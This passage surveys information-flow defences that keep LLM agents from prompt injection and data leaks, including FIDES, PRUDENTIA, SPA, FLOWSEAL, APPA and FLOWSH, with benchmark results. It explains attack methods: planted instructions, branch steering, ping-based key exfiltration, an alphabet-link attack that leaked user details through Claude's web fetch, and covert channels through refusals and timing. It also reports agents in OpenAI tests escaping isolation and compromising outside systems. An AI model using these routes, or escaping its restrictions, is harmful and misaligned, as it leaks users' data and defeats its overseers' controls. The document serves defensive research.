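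3. FIDES compares each part's label with the label of the conversation. It leaves a part visible if its label is no more restrictive. Otherwise it stores the part in a variable, with its label, and shows the model only the variable's name.
4. The model requests another call and may use the name as an argument.
5. FIDES replaces the name with the stored value and its label. The software then checks the labels on the call and its arguments, and runs the tool only if the policy allows it.

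The model might therefore see that three emails arrived and when, but it would see only variable names in place of their subjects and text, so its context stays trusted.

A call and its arguments can now have different labels. For example, a policy can allow untrusted text in the body of a message but require that the decision to send it and the choice of recipient come from a trusted context. An agent that reads everything into one context can't make this distinction, because the join rule labels the whole call as untrusted.

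### Forwarding a report and carrying out a to-do list

A user might ask an agent to forward a supplier's latest report to a colleague. The agent fetches the report, receives a variable name in place of its text, and uses that name as the body of the email. It can do this without reading the text, so any instructions planted in the report reach the colleague but can't cause the agent to make another tool call.

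Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Let d be one possible state of the user's data, and S(d) the set of all sequences of tool calls and final replies that complete the task in that state. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every state:

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d.

Summarising the report before sending it is also data-independent, because the same calls work whatever the report contains. The quarantined model can read the report and write the summary into a new variable, and the planner can send that variable without reading it.

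Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The list might include booking a room or paying a plumber, and these tasks need different calls. The user's request is therefore data-dependent, so the planner has to learn something about the list before it can choose its next call.

FIDES has a tool that reveals a variable's contents to the planner. If the planner uses it on the list, the planner's context becomes untrusted, and the trusted-action policy blocks the booking or payment that follows. This protection makes the agent less useful, because harmless and malicious lists have the same label and the policy blocks the user's own task in both cases.

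### Restricted answers

The planner sometimes needs only a small part of the hidden information. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planner can ask the quarantined model whether any does and require a yes-or-no answer. Constrained decoding enforces this restriction by preventing the model from generating any token that would break the required format. If the answer is yes, the planner asks for the date and participants in another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

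The yes-or-no answer still comes from an untrusted email, so strictly it makes the context untrusted, but a policy can make an exception for answers that can carry so little information. The planner can also offer a menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding the email. This would let the agent handle a to-do list only if every item is on the menu. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) bases its design on such restrictions. It lets the quarantined agent return several values at once, provided each has a restricted type and none is free text.

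The quarantined model can still give a false answer when its choices are restricted. Planted text might lead it to choose "forward the email" when nobody asked for that, and the planner would then forward the email. The attacker would have selected an action that the planner had already offered, without adding a new one.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two-model pattern to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes a complete program in advance, with branches for whatever might appear, and a quarantined model examines the screen to select a branch. In one example of what the paper calls branch steering, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The plan includes a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the fake one and opens the attacker's website.

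These plans give an attacker many branches to choose from. They averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for the simulated tasks in AgentDojo. Foerster and colleagues considered two checks and developed an attack to test the limits of each. The checks compare the quarantined model's answer with either the page's underlying code or another model's reading of the screen. They used no information-flow policies, because a click can do anything from closing a notice to deleting a file, depending on where it lands.

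A false answer can also leak data directly. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, assumes that the attacker controls the quarantined model's answers, which may depend on everything in the query, including secrets. If the planner gives that model a stranger's email and the user's private notes and prompts it to draft a reply, the draft may contain any of the notes. The agent then sends the draft to the stranger as planned, without an extra tool call.

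Dongol judges security by comparing an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys planted text. For example, a user may authorise an assistant to send a calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. If planted text makes the assistant send the calendar, that is not a leak by this standard, because a genuine request would have obtained the same information. It is a leak if the planted text makes the assistant add a password-reset code to the reply, which no genuine request would have obtained. A designer can reduce the risk by giving the quarantined model only the private data each query needs.

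### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to use them. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either.

AgentDojo's automatic scoring still counted three attacks on FIDES as successful. Costa and colleagues inspected the attacks counted as successful against all the planners and rejected those that broke no policy. In some of these, the benchmark had counted a tool call that the software blocked. In others, the policy permitted the action, or the attacker only made the assistant give the user a misleading recommendation, which FIDES does not try to prevent.

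The policies therefore provided the security, and the variables made the agent more useful under them. The table averages the four environments equally.

| Planner | Policies | Tasks completed with GPT-4o | Tasks completed with o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES | Off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic | On | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES | On | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner under the same policies. With o1, it completed 16 points more, but still 23 points fewer than an unprotected basic planner. GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. The basic planner remained better at travel tasks because, even in an untrusted context, the policies allowed many of the tools those tasks require.

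About a fifth of the 97 tasks are data-dependent. They make up 5% of the office tasks but more than 40% of those in banking and Slack. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the resulting payments and account changes as intended. Restricted answers might have let the agent complete some of these tasks, but the experiment did not include constrained decoding. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that the evaluation did not use the exception for such answers.

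The attacks failed partly because of how the researchers assigned labels. They marked a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, so no planted instruction could be labeled trusted. A company deploying the system would not know in advance which fields attackers would use.

The tested policies also allowed attacks that change a value instead of triggering a new call. For payments, the software checked whether the decision to pay came from a trusted context but ignored the labels on the arguments, so a false account number in a variable would have passed. The email rule required only a permitted recipient or a trusted decision to send, so it would have allowed the draft reply containing private notes. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments, but it would block many legitimate messages.

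Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available to developers as an experimental part of its Agent Framework. By default, the software moves untrusted tool results into variables. But if a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats its results as trusted and public, which disables both protections for that data. Microsoft asked developers whether it should make "untrusted" the default instead.

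Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes related prototypes, including one in GitHub's command-line coding agent. GitHub's MCP server can label content from public code repositories as public and untrusted, and content from private ones as private and trusted. These labels are convenient but can be wrong, because a private repository can contain text from outsiders, just as a company's Jira system can contain a stranger's support ticket. The coding agent's checks did not yet cover every GitHub tool, or any MCP server other than GitHub's.

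### PRUDENTIA and the cost of human approval

FIDES does not give its planner the policies, so the planner may reveal a variable it did not need and then be unable to send an email. PRUDENTIA, which Kolluri and colleagues presented in February 2026, extends FIDES by including each tool's policy in the tool's description and showing the planner the current label of its context. Before revealing a variable, the planner must explain why this is necessary and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

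It can then reveal the contents with or without asking the user for endorsement. Endorsement suits tasks like the ten-item to-do list. But if the user only wants to read some appointment descriptions and a password-reset link, the agent has no consequential action to take afterward. In a recorded run of that task, PRUDENTIA revealed the text without endorsement, let its context become untrusted, and finished without asking the user anything.

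Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to agents with strict policies. Studies counted a task as failed if a policy blocked it, but let the unprotected agent make any call without approval. Products commonly ask the user before consequential actions, so the researchers also measured how much human help each agent needed. For a run τ, let v(τ) be the number of times the agent needs the user's approval or endorsement. They used two measures:

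- Human-in-the-loop load is the sum of v(τ) over all successfully completed tasks.
- TCR@k is the task completion rate with at most k interventions per task. It is the number of successful runs with v(τ) ≤ k, divided by the number of all tasks.

Suppose an agent completes three of four tasks, needing no interventions for the first, one for the second and three for the third. Its load is 4, its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@1 is 50%, and its TCR@3 is 75%.

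The researchers ran four agents on AgentDojo, five times each. The basic agent asked for approval of every consequential call, and the others only when a call violated a policy. These are the results with GPT-5:

| Agent | Completed with no interventions | Completed with unlimited interventions | Total interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Basic with labels | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
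| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA completed slightly more tasks than FIDES with less than a fifth of the interventions. The advantage was smaller with o3-mini and o4-mini, where PRUDENTIA completed 59% of tasks without intervention, compared with 50% and 53% for FIDES. With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA completed 42.5%, fewer than the 50.3% for FIDES. Planning around policies seems to require a model that reasons well.

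The load excludes failed tasks, so an agent that fails at the difficult ones can appear to need little supervision. With GPT-4o, FIDES needed 7.8 interventions and completed 56.3% of tasks, while the basic agent with labels needed 39.4 and completed 72.2%. TCR@k avoids this problem because its denominator includes every task.

For both measures, Kolluri and colleagues also assumed an ideal user who would approve every required intervention in a successful run and stop malicious calls. No one reviewed the requests, so the experiment does not show whether people would endorse a malicious to-do list. Fewer requests should at least reduce approval fatigue.

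PRUDENTIA had its clearest success on WASP, a set of attacks on agents that use simulated versions of Reddit and the code-hosting site GitLab. The system replaced all text written by the sites' users with variables. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no human help. However, the agents only had to upvote a post or comment on one. Both tasks are data-independent, so the planner never had to read the posts.

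With GPT-4o, PRUDENTIA's additional planning made it cost about four to ten times as much per task as the basic agent with labels, although its average cost per task was still below seven US cents in every environment.

### Protection across successive requests

FIDES and PRUDENTIA treat each benchmark task separately, but a real assistant may save a result and use it days later. *SPA*, from August 2026, gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to retrieve an invoice and remember its details. An attacker has put a false account number and instructions for the agent in the invoice. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The instructions could take over the planner if it reads the stored invoice, and the false number could misdirect the payment even if the planner works correctly.

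SPA calls its planner once for each request, before running any tool. The planner writes a complete program from six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query a quarantined model, display something, choose between branches, or repeat steps for each item in a list. Another component then works out the labels for the whole program and rejects it if any tool call, including its arguments, would violate the policy. For example, it could block a payment to an untrusted account number. After a rejection, SPA abandons the request, because the planner could eventually produce a plan that passes if it were allowed to keep trying.

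SPA also blocks some leaks that explicit secrecy allows. Every step in a branch inherits the label of the condition that selects the branch. In the earlier example of an agent that opens one of two web pages depending on a test result, both calls to open a page would be labeled confidential, and the check would reject them.

After a successful run, SPA stores each result with its label. For the next request, the planner receives only the result's format and descriptions it wrote earlier, such as "details of the Acme invoice", so it can identify a relevant result without access to the contents. When a plan retrieves the result, the result keeps its original label, so an account number labeled untrusted on Monday is still treated as untrusted on Tuesday.

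To test this, the researchers divided AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. They used the small model GPT-5.4 nano and ran the original tasks for comparison. In the version of SPA that lets its planner read the installed tools' descriptions, the results were:

| Tasks | Label checks | Completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | Off | 53.0% | 0.4% |
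| Single request | On | 29.0% | 0.0% |
| Successive requests | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Successive requests | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

Label checks nearly halved the completion rate, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. The checks could hardly improve security in this test because writing the plan in advance had already stopped almost every attack. Two of the successes AgentDojo recorded with the checks on were runs in which SPA had rejected the plan.

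The test provides little evidence about delayed attacks. The attack success rate was only 0.6% even when the researchers turned off label checks and let later planners read the stored results directly, but *SPA* acknowledges that the planted text was a weak test of that route. There is better evidence that agents can reuse hidden results. When an earlier request had stored the necessary result, the later plan retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them.

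### Attackers outside the threat model

FIDES and PRUDENTIA assume that attacks come only through data. They trust the tools' code and descriptions, so a malicious description could influence every later decision without changing the context's label. These designs therefore do not address the weather server that requested a bank balance, or most of the companion tools in *Les Dissonances*.

Dongol's proofs also exclude malicious tools and any tool whose reply depends on the query. An attacker who runs a search engine, for example, may receive private data in the query and can choose the reply after reading it.

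SPA's threat model includes malicious tools and false tool descriptions. A company can limit how confidential the data sent to each tool may be, which restricts what a dishonest operator can collect. But the standard version shows the planner the installed tools' descriptions. An optional version avoids this by planning with invented tools, as ACE does, and matching them to real ones afterwards. About three-quarters of its runs failed at the matching step. With label checks on, it completed 6.7% of single-request tasks and 9.7% of the longer conversations. The attacks in both tests came through tool results, so the tests did not measure how well SPA resists a malicious tool.

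## Tests of checks placed between the agent and its recipients

A reference monitor is code outside the model that checks every action the agent requests against a set policy, then permits or rejects it. It runs whenever the agent acts, however the model interprets the request, whereas the privacy instructions that Shim and colleagues defeated took effect only if the model recognised a request for information. Three systems from 2026 place this check at different points. FLOWSEAL examines messages and shared edits, APPA examines tool calls, and FLOWSH examines the file changes and network requests that a command produces.

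### Requirements for a reference monitor

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defines the trusted computing base as everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold, including the monitor, the policy, the operating system and any labels. The agent must not be able to tamper with these parts, and the monitor must check every action the agent takes. According to the paper, a second language model makes a weak monitor because there is no exact specification to verify it against and an attacker can write inputs that mislead it.

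At one time, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could contact unknown domains, but not before running ping, which tests whether another computer responds. Text planted in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in a domain name for ping to look up.

Agents also found such a gap without an outside attacker. During internal tests at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off, agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. They could all use a service that supplied software packages and could make outside requests for them. The agents used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The restrictions covered the agents' own connections but not the service's, much as a content security policy did not cover the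 Microsoft server that relayed data in EchoLeak.

A monitor that checks tool calls receives only the actions an agent declares, as *Kairos* (2026) points out. The *Kairos* monitor therefore examines all input and output of the agent's isolated environment. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a way to enforce this for network traffic by running tools in an environment whose only network route leads to the monitor, so direct connections to outside servers fail. Monitoring at this level shows which files and connections are used, but not whose diagnosis a message contains. A monitor that checks tool calls has more of that information but can miss what a tool does internally.

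### FLOWSEAL

Shim and colleagues designed FLOWSEAL to stop disclosures to people who ask for private data under a pretext. Before the agent starts work, the data's owner registers sensitive records, or software does so using email senders and document permissions. Each entry contains the text, its owner and the people allowed to receive it. The interceptor, which is the monitor in this design, then handles tool calls as follows:

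1. It runs calls that read data and notes any registered records in the results.
2. For a call that writes or shares something, it extracts the content and the destination. It allows the call if the owner has approved the recipient and blocks it if the recipient is on a list of untrusted parties.
3. For any other recipient, it looks up the records that the agent may have read and the recipient may not receive. If there are none, it allows the call.
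4. Otherwise, it gives those records and the proposed output to a separate model, the content checker, which returns only "safe" or "blocked".

FLOWSEAL assumes from the start that the agent has read every registered record, so most messages to unfamiliar recipients go to the checker. The checker does not receive the conversation in which Emily Evans presents her request as shared editing, but it could still receive her wording if the agent copies it into the output.

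Shim and colleagues prove that content derived from a protected record can reach an unauthorised recipient only if the checker wrongly returns "safe". The proof guarantees that the checker runs, but not that its answer is right. FIDES avoids this dependence on the checker's answer by applying the restrictions on the model's inputs to all of its output, but this also blocks harmless messages.

In the tests, the checker was usually right. Under the shared-editing attack, 0.5% of sensitive items leaked. The rate was 2.3% for the clean-up attack and 2.2% for the two-channel attack, whereas the staged privacy instructions had let through 44 to 76%. Across all eight sets of attacks, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3%. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers removed or replaced them one at a time:

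| Version of FLOWSEAL | Leakage under shared editing | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Without guidance in the agent's instructions | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| Without the interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always returns "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checker always returns "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

When the checker always returned "blocked", the agent completed no tasks, because every recipient was unfamiliar and the simulated owners never answered requests for permission. The system's usefulness in this test therefore depended entirely on the model call that it also relied on for security.

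Leakage rose to 8.8% without the guidance, even though the interceptor and checker were still running. This suggests that the agent's behaviour still affects how much leaks, although Shim and colleagues describe the guidance as unnecessary for security. An agent that makes more attempts to disclose something gives the checker more chances to err. When a message is blocked, the agent rewrites it and tries again, and paraphrases are the disclosures the checker misses most often.

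The best baseline, a simple instruction to check for consent, completed 75.9% of the harmless tasks, and FLOWSEAL completed almost as many. None of these tasks required private information. FLOWSEAL is much better at withholding private information than at sharing it with permission. In a test where the owner agreed to a disclosure whenever the agent asked, FLOWSEAL delivered only 32.7% of the authorised items, while the other defences delivered 61.0 to 85.6%. This was partly because FLOWSEAL's agent asked for consent less often.

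The interceptor also leaves some calls unchecked. It keeps one list of functions that read and another of functions that write or share, and it runs any unlisted function without a check. It doesn't check the arguments of functions that read, so if fetching a web page counts as reading, the address could carry data out. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) rejects unknown tools and examines every argument. It also checks for derived values that have been registered, so it can block a figure calculated from someone's income even if the income itself does not appear.

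FLOWSEAL can protect only registered records, and in one recorded failure it released an unregistered health detail. In the live test on Gmail and Notion accounts, the clean-up attack obtained nothing word for word from an agent with FLOWSEAL, but the test did not count paraphrased leaks.

### Over-restriction after an untrusted read

A monitor that strictly applies the join rule can stop an agent from doing useful work, because reading one public web page early in a task may block every later payment or internal update. Researchers call this accumulation of restrictions label creep.

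Dividing the work among several agents can help, because each has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated tasks of 20 interdependent tool calls spread over five agents, without using a language model. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent making them had received some. When four of the 20 calls introduced sensitive data, this share was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator than when agents communicated directly, because restrictions from all the agents accumulated in the coordinator's context.

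Adding agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the spread, but if every agent can contact every other, the number of links to monitor grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Even the best arrangement did not prevent label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need authorised ways to relax labels. Their simulation counts restricted calls, some of which a real policy would allow, so it does not show how many tasks would fail.

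Another approach is to estimate which inputs affected an output and keep only their labels. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50% of the unnecessary labels but missed a necessary label in 3.9% of episodes. Under a policy like that of FIDES, it blocked all 34 tool calls that carried out an attack. If the estimate is wrong and a necessary label is dropped, the data loses that label's protection.

### APPA and the label after the call

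Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, keep the strict rule and add ways to continue after a block. Their labels contain a set of permitted readers, R, and a level of trust, t, and combine by the join rule. Before a tool runs, APPA calculates the label that the context would have afterwards, using what the tool's description for the monitor, its contract, declares about the result:

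label after the call = (R ∩ R_tool, min(t, t_tool)).

This matters for a tool that reads and sends data in one step, such as the tool in one test scenario that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to an outside lawyer. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so {internal, external} may read its context. Under the tool's contract, only {internal} may read the ledger.

A monitor that checks the context's existing label finds that {external} is a subset of {internal, external} and allows the call. The tool reads the ledger and emails it, and the context's label changes to {internal} only after the email is sent. Checking the arguments would not prevent the leak, because the agent supplies only the name of the ledger and an address.

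APPA instead calculates {internal, external} ∩ {internal} = {internal} before the tool runs. The outside lawyer is not in this set, so APPA blocks the call. This works only if the tool's contract is accurate. APPA checks the actual result again before adding it to the context, but this second check cannot undo an email the tool has already sent.

After a call is blocked, the agent cannot make the recipient acceptable by reading more data, because intersecting sets of permitted readers can only remove readers. APPA therefore lists the other options the policy permits. A registered authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, can approve that exact call once. This approval leaves the context's label unchanged, so it does not permit similar calls later. A registered program can remove the sensitive details from the data. If a required step is missing, such as recording legal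 clearance, the agent can complete it first.

### Temporary branches

APPA can also prevent an untrusted read from restricting the main agent. Suppose a support agent needs facts from a public issue tracker before it updates an internal database. If it reads the tracker itself, the policy will block the update. Instead, it starts a temporary branch, a copy of the agent with the same conversation and label. When the branch reads the tracker, the branch's context becomes untrusted, but the main agent's label does not change.

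Before the branch reads anything, the main agent sets the format of the answer, for example a ticket number, a severity level and the name of a component from a list. The branch cannot return free text. When it finishes, the system checks the answer against the format, returns the values and discards the branch's conversation, including any planted instructions. The main agent can then update the database if the deployer has decided to treat values in this format as trusted.

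The branch must start with the main agent's label. If it started with a clean label, an agent could read a confidential file, start a branch that inherited the conversation, and have the branch send out the file's contents. Discarding a branch does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes a similar design. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, a subagent in this design can still use tools when it reads untrusted data, but its own label restricts how it uses them.

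As with restricted answers in FIDES, planted text can still make the branch report a false value, such as the wrong severity. The value can also carry confidential data that the branch has read. For example, a five-digit ticket number has 100,000 possible values, so it can encode any four-digit password. APPA therefore requires the deployer to decide who may read the returned value.

### APPA's test results

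Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks, and on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios they designed to exercise APPA's mechanisms. They ran each task ten times on each of three models, five times with normal instructions and five times with instructions that encouraged the agent to follow planted text. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA's protection.

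Setting the chance of no success in 1,320 independent runs, (1 − p)¹³²⁰, to 5% gives the upper limit on the success rate p at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1320) ≈ 0.23%.

This limit applies only to attacks like those tested. The runs were not independent, because they repeated each of 44 task designs 30 times. If all repetitions of a design had the same outcome, there would effectively be 44 trials, and the limit would be 6.6%. Many runs also had no violation for APPA to stop. Under a permissive policy, only 30 to 38% of Bench-Corp runs ended in a violation.

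On Bench-Corp, APPA completed 87 to 91% of tasks, nearly as many as with the permissive policy. Most of these completions depended on the recovery methods. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the three models, completion fell from 88% to 56.5% without branches and to 35% when the agent could not use the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in either case. On AgentThreatBench, APPA completed 64.2 to 76.7% of tasks, 14 to 28 percentage points fewer than an unprotected agent, though some tasks failed because the scoring required an exact phrase.

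Two configurations of FIDES completed only 36 to 46% of the Bench-Corp tasks, with violations in 26 to 35% of runs. But Kravchenko and colleagues wrote the policies for both systems, and the FIDES policies lacked several of the scenarios' rules, such as those specifying exactly who may receive a document. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how FIDES would perform with equally detailed policies.

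### FLOWSH

APPA relies on a tool's contract to predict what a call will do. Such predictions are difficult for a shell, the program that users and agents use to run text commands. FLOWSH, which Kim and colleagues built, therefore runs each command in a sandbox and observes its effects. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, and all network traffic passes through a proxy. The command starts with the label of the agent's context, and FLOWSH adds the restrictions of each file and website the command uses.

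The command makes its file changes on a temporary layer above the real files. It can read its own changes, but other programs can't. When the command finishes, FLOWSH checks the changed files against the policy. If the policy allows all the changes, FLOWSH applies them. Otherwise, it asks the user to approve or reject them together. Applying only some could leave the files inconsistent, for example if a command renames a file and the policy blocks the matching change in a settings file.

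Network requests need a different method because nobody can take back data that a server has received. FLOWSH checks each request before sending it, using the current label. If the policy forbids the request, the proxy blocks it, and the command continues without a normal response. The agent can then ask the user to approve that destination before it runs a new command. *Kairos* also delays some effects, and notes that the monitor must tell the agent about a refusal, or the agent would continue as if the action had happened.

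FLOWSH stores a label with each file, in the part of the file system that identifies the file regardless of its name. The restrictions therefore survive a restart and apply even when a later command opens the file through another path. Commands in the sandbox cannot change these labels. FLOWSH treats a file without a label as untrusted and readable only by the user. If the monitor may have missed a file, FLOWSH treats the command as if it could have read anything.

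Kim and colleagues tested FLOWSH with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and programming tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with three sandboxes and a simpler system that labels only the agent's context. In one setting, an ideal approver allowed everything except actions influenced by an attack. In the other, nobody was available to approve anything. These are the results for the 17 tasks:

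| Defence | Completed with approver | Approvals per completed task | Completed without approver | Attack success without approver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive sandbox | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on agent only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| FLOWSH | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

With an approver, FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than the permissive sandbox, but its completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals and completed 67.8% of tasks, compared with 77.5%. About a quarter of its failures there occurred because FLOWSH ends all of a command's processes when the command finishes, so the agent cannot leave a server running.

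The reductions are large partly because the permissive sandbox used for comparison asked for approval before every shell command, including those that only read files. Compared with the simpler labelling system, FLOWSH reduced approvals on the 17 tasks by a factor of only 1.6, though it also completed many more tasks.

FLOWSH was over-restrictive mainly in tasks that combined untrusted and confidential data. It completed 77.8% of runs of these tasks with an approver and 22.2% without. It completed every run of the other tasks, with or without an approver.

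The attack tests assumed that once planted text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote, so the results depend on the monitor and not on the model's own resistance. FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks when there was no approver. In 39 of the 45 runs with an approver, the first approval request was for the attack itself, so a user would not have had to answer harmless requests first. But the tests covered only attacks that overwrite a protected file or send private data directly to the attacker's server, not attacks that use more indirect channels.

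### Trusted parts and sources of labels

These monitors do not have to trust the agent's model to obey the policy, but each depends on other parts and on people who write the labels:

| System | Who sets the labels | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| FLOWSEAL | The data's owner, or software that reads existing permissions | The tools, the lists of functions and the content checker |
| APPA | The deployer, through a contract for each tool | The contracts, the approving authorities and the programs that clean or relabel data |
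| FLOWSH | Whoever configures the labels for folders and websites | The operating system, the sandbox, the tool descriptions and the approver |

APPA lets a deployer start before every tool has a contract. It marks results from tools without one as unknown, and blocks a sensitive action unless it can first resolve their labels. FLOWSH gives one label to everything from a website, which is too coarse for a site like GitHub, where trusted colleagues and strangers both post.

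In the FLOWSH tests, the researchers labelled sites that distribute software packages as trusted. The policy allowed data from a trusted context to go anywhere. A malicious package from one of these sites could leave the context trusted, so it might send out private project files without triggering an approval request. Kim and colleagues note that an administrator can remove this rule, but users may then have to approve more harmless actions.

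A monitor may also rely on information that an attacker can change. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a formally verified monitor, gives the example of an altered company directory. The monitor correctly looks up a colleague's address there, gets the attacker's address and permits the email.

### Information in refusals, choices and timing

Refusing access can itself leak information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an attack in which planted text directs an agent to a protected file. The monitor refuses access, but the agent learns that the file exists because the error is "permission denied" rather than "file not found". The agent then emails this fact to the attacker. A system that labels only tool results allows the email, because the agent never received any protected data. A single refusal reveals little, but repeated attempts could show which files or records a company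 has.

Chinaei's monitor records each refusal and marks the next tool call as possibly influenced by it. In a test of three attacks, it blocked all three, including one that exploited a refusal, while a simpler label tracker missed them. Three scenarios are too few to show how often the monitor would block harmless calls. It may also miss a refusal's influence if an unrelated call comes first. FLOWSEAL limits what its refusals reveal by having the checker return a single word. APPA's more detailed refusals help an honest agent recover, but they also give a manipulated agent more information about the policy.

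An agent can also leak data through its choice of action, for example by opening one of two public pages depending on a medical result. FLOWSH blocks both requests if the command has read the result in an untrusted context and neither site is a permitted reader, because it checks the request itself as well as its contents. APPA can do the same if the tool's contract lists the website as a recipient. FLOWSEAL could catch the leak only if its interceptor treats opening a page as a write and its checker recognises what the choice means. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* uses hostile encoders to measure how much information still passes its checks through channels that remain open.

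Leaks through the timing of requests are harder to control. Kravchenko and colleagues exclude timing channels from APPA's guarantees, and Shim and colleagues exclude network traffic analysis. Even correctly blocking a request can reveal information. For example, if an agent contacts a public website every few minutes and its requests stop when it opens a confidential file, the site's owner could infer that the agent has read something sensitive.

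## The record of traffic limits and approvals in products

FLOWSH and similar monitors track where data came from to decide whether it may leave. Most commercial products use simpler controls, which restrict the addresses an agent can contact or require the user to approve its actions. Vendors can apply these controls to data that nobody has labeled. But each control depends on an assumption about web addresses, online services or users, and several of these assumptions have proved false.

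### Anthropic's rule for web addresses

Claude reads web pages with a tool called web fetch. Many leaks through web requests require the model to write private data into an address, so Anthropic restricts which addresses the tool can open. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, developer documentation from mid-2026, an address must have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or a search result. Ordinary software checks this, so the wording of a planted text can't change the outcome. The restriction also prevents Claude from building addresses it needs, such as one that contains the search terms for a query on a particular site.

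*How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got past this rule in Claude's chat application. The application remembers facts from earlier conversations, so it can hold private data even if the user has connected no accounts. Paul built a website and claimed on it that the user's name was needed to see its contents. The site had one link for each letter of the alphabet. Claude followed the link for the first letter, then chose from further links to spell out the rest. The tool accepted each address because Claude had read it on the previous page. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer from the sequence of requests. The site showed these pages only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, which made the attack harder for anyone else to notice.

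The rule was based on the assumption that an address the model did not write cannot carry the model's data. No single address in Paul's attack contained anything private, but each choice among 26 links can carry up to 4.7 bits of information. Anthropic responded by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. It did not pay Paul a reward, saying its staff had already found the problem. The fix makes Claude less convenient to use, because it can no longer go from a table of contents to a chapter unless a search returns the chapter or the user pastes in the address.

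Developers who build their own applications on Claude get a different default. Anthropic's *Web fetch 工具*, a Chinese edition of the documentation that covers models released in September 2026, still lists links on previously fetched pages as permitted. Paul's method could therefore work in such an application unless the developer uses a newer setting to exclude these links. The number of fetches is also unlimited by default, but a developer can cap it for each turn of the conversation. A cap of five would let alphabetical links reveal at most five letters per turn.

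The developer version also accepts addresses from the results of the developer's own tools. If one of these tools runs code, Claude can write a program that prints an address containing private data. The printed address then counts as part of the conversation, so web fetch will open it. The documentation warns about this and explains how to exclude the tool. When Anthropic introduced web fetch in September 2025, Willison noticed that a stranger's links can also count as the user's own, because developers often paste outside text into the user's message.

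Anthropic has since made the tool refuse URLs that seem to contain a password or an access key, unless the credential came from the user's message or the system instructions. This could stop the theft of an access token, but not of a customer's home address, which doesn't look like a credential.

According to the *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic introduced an address rule on 7 October 2026 for Managed Agents, a service that runs developers' agents on Anthropic's infrastructure. This version is stricter in one respect, because it does not count addresses printed by shell commands or returned by MCP tools. It still counts links on pages the agent fetched earlier. The mid-2026 documentation advised developers to use web fetch only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive, which rules out many of the tasks people want agents for.

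### OpenAI's index of public addresses

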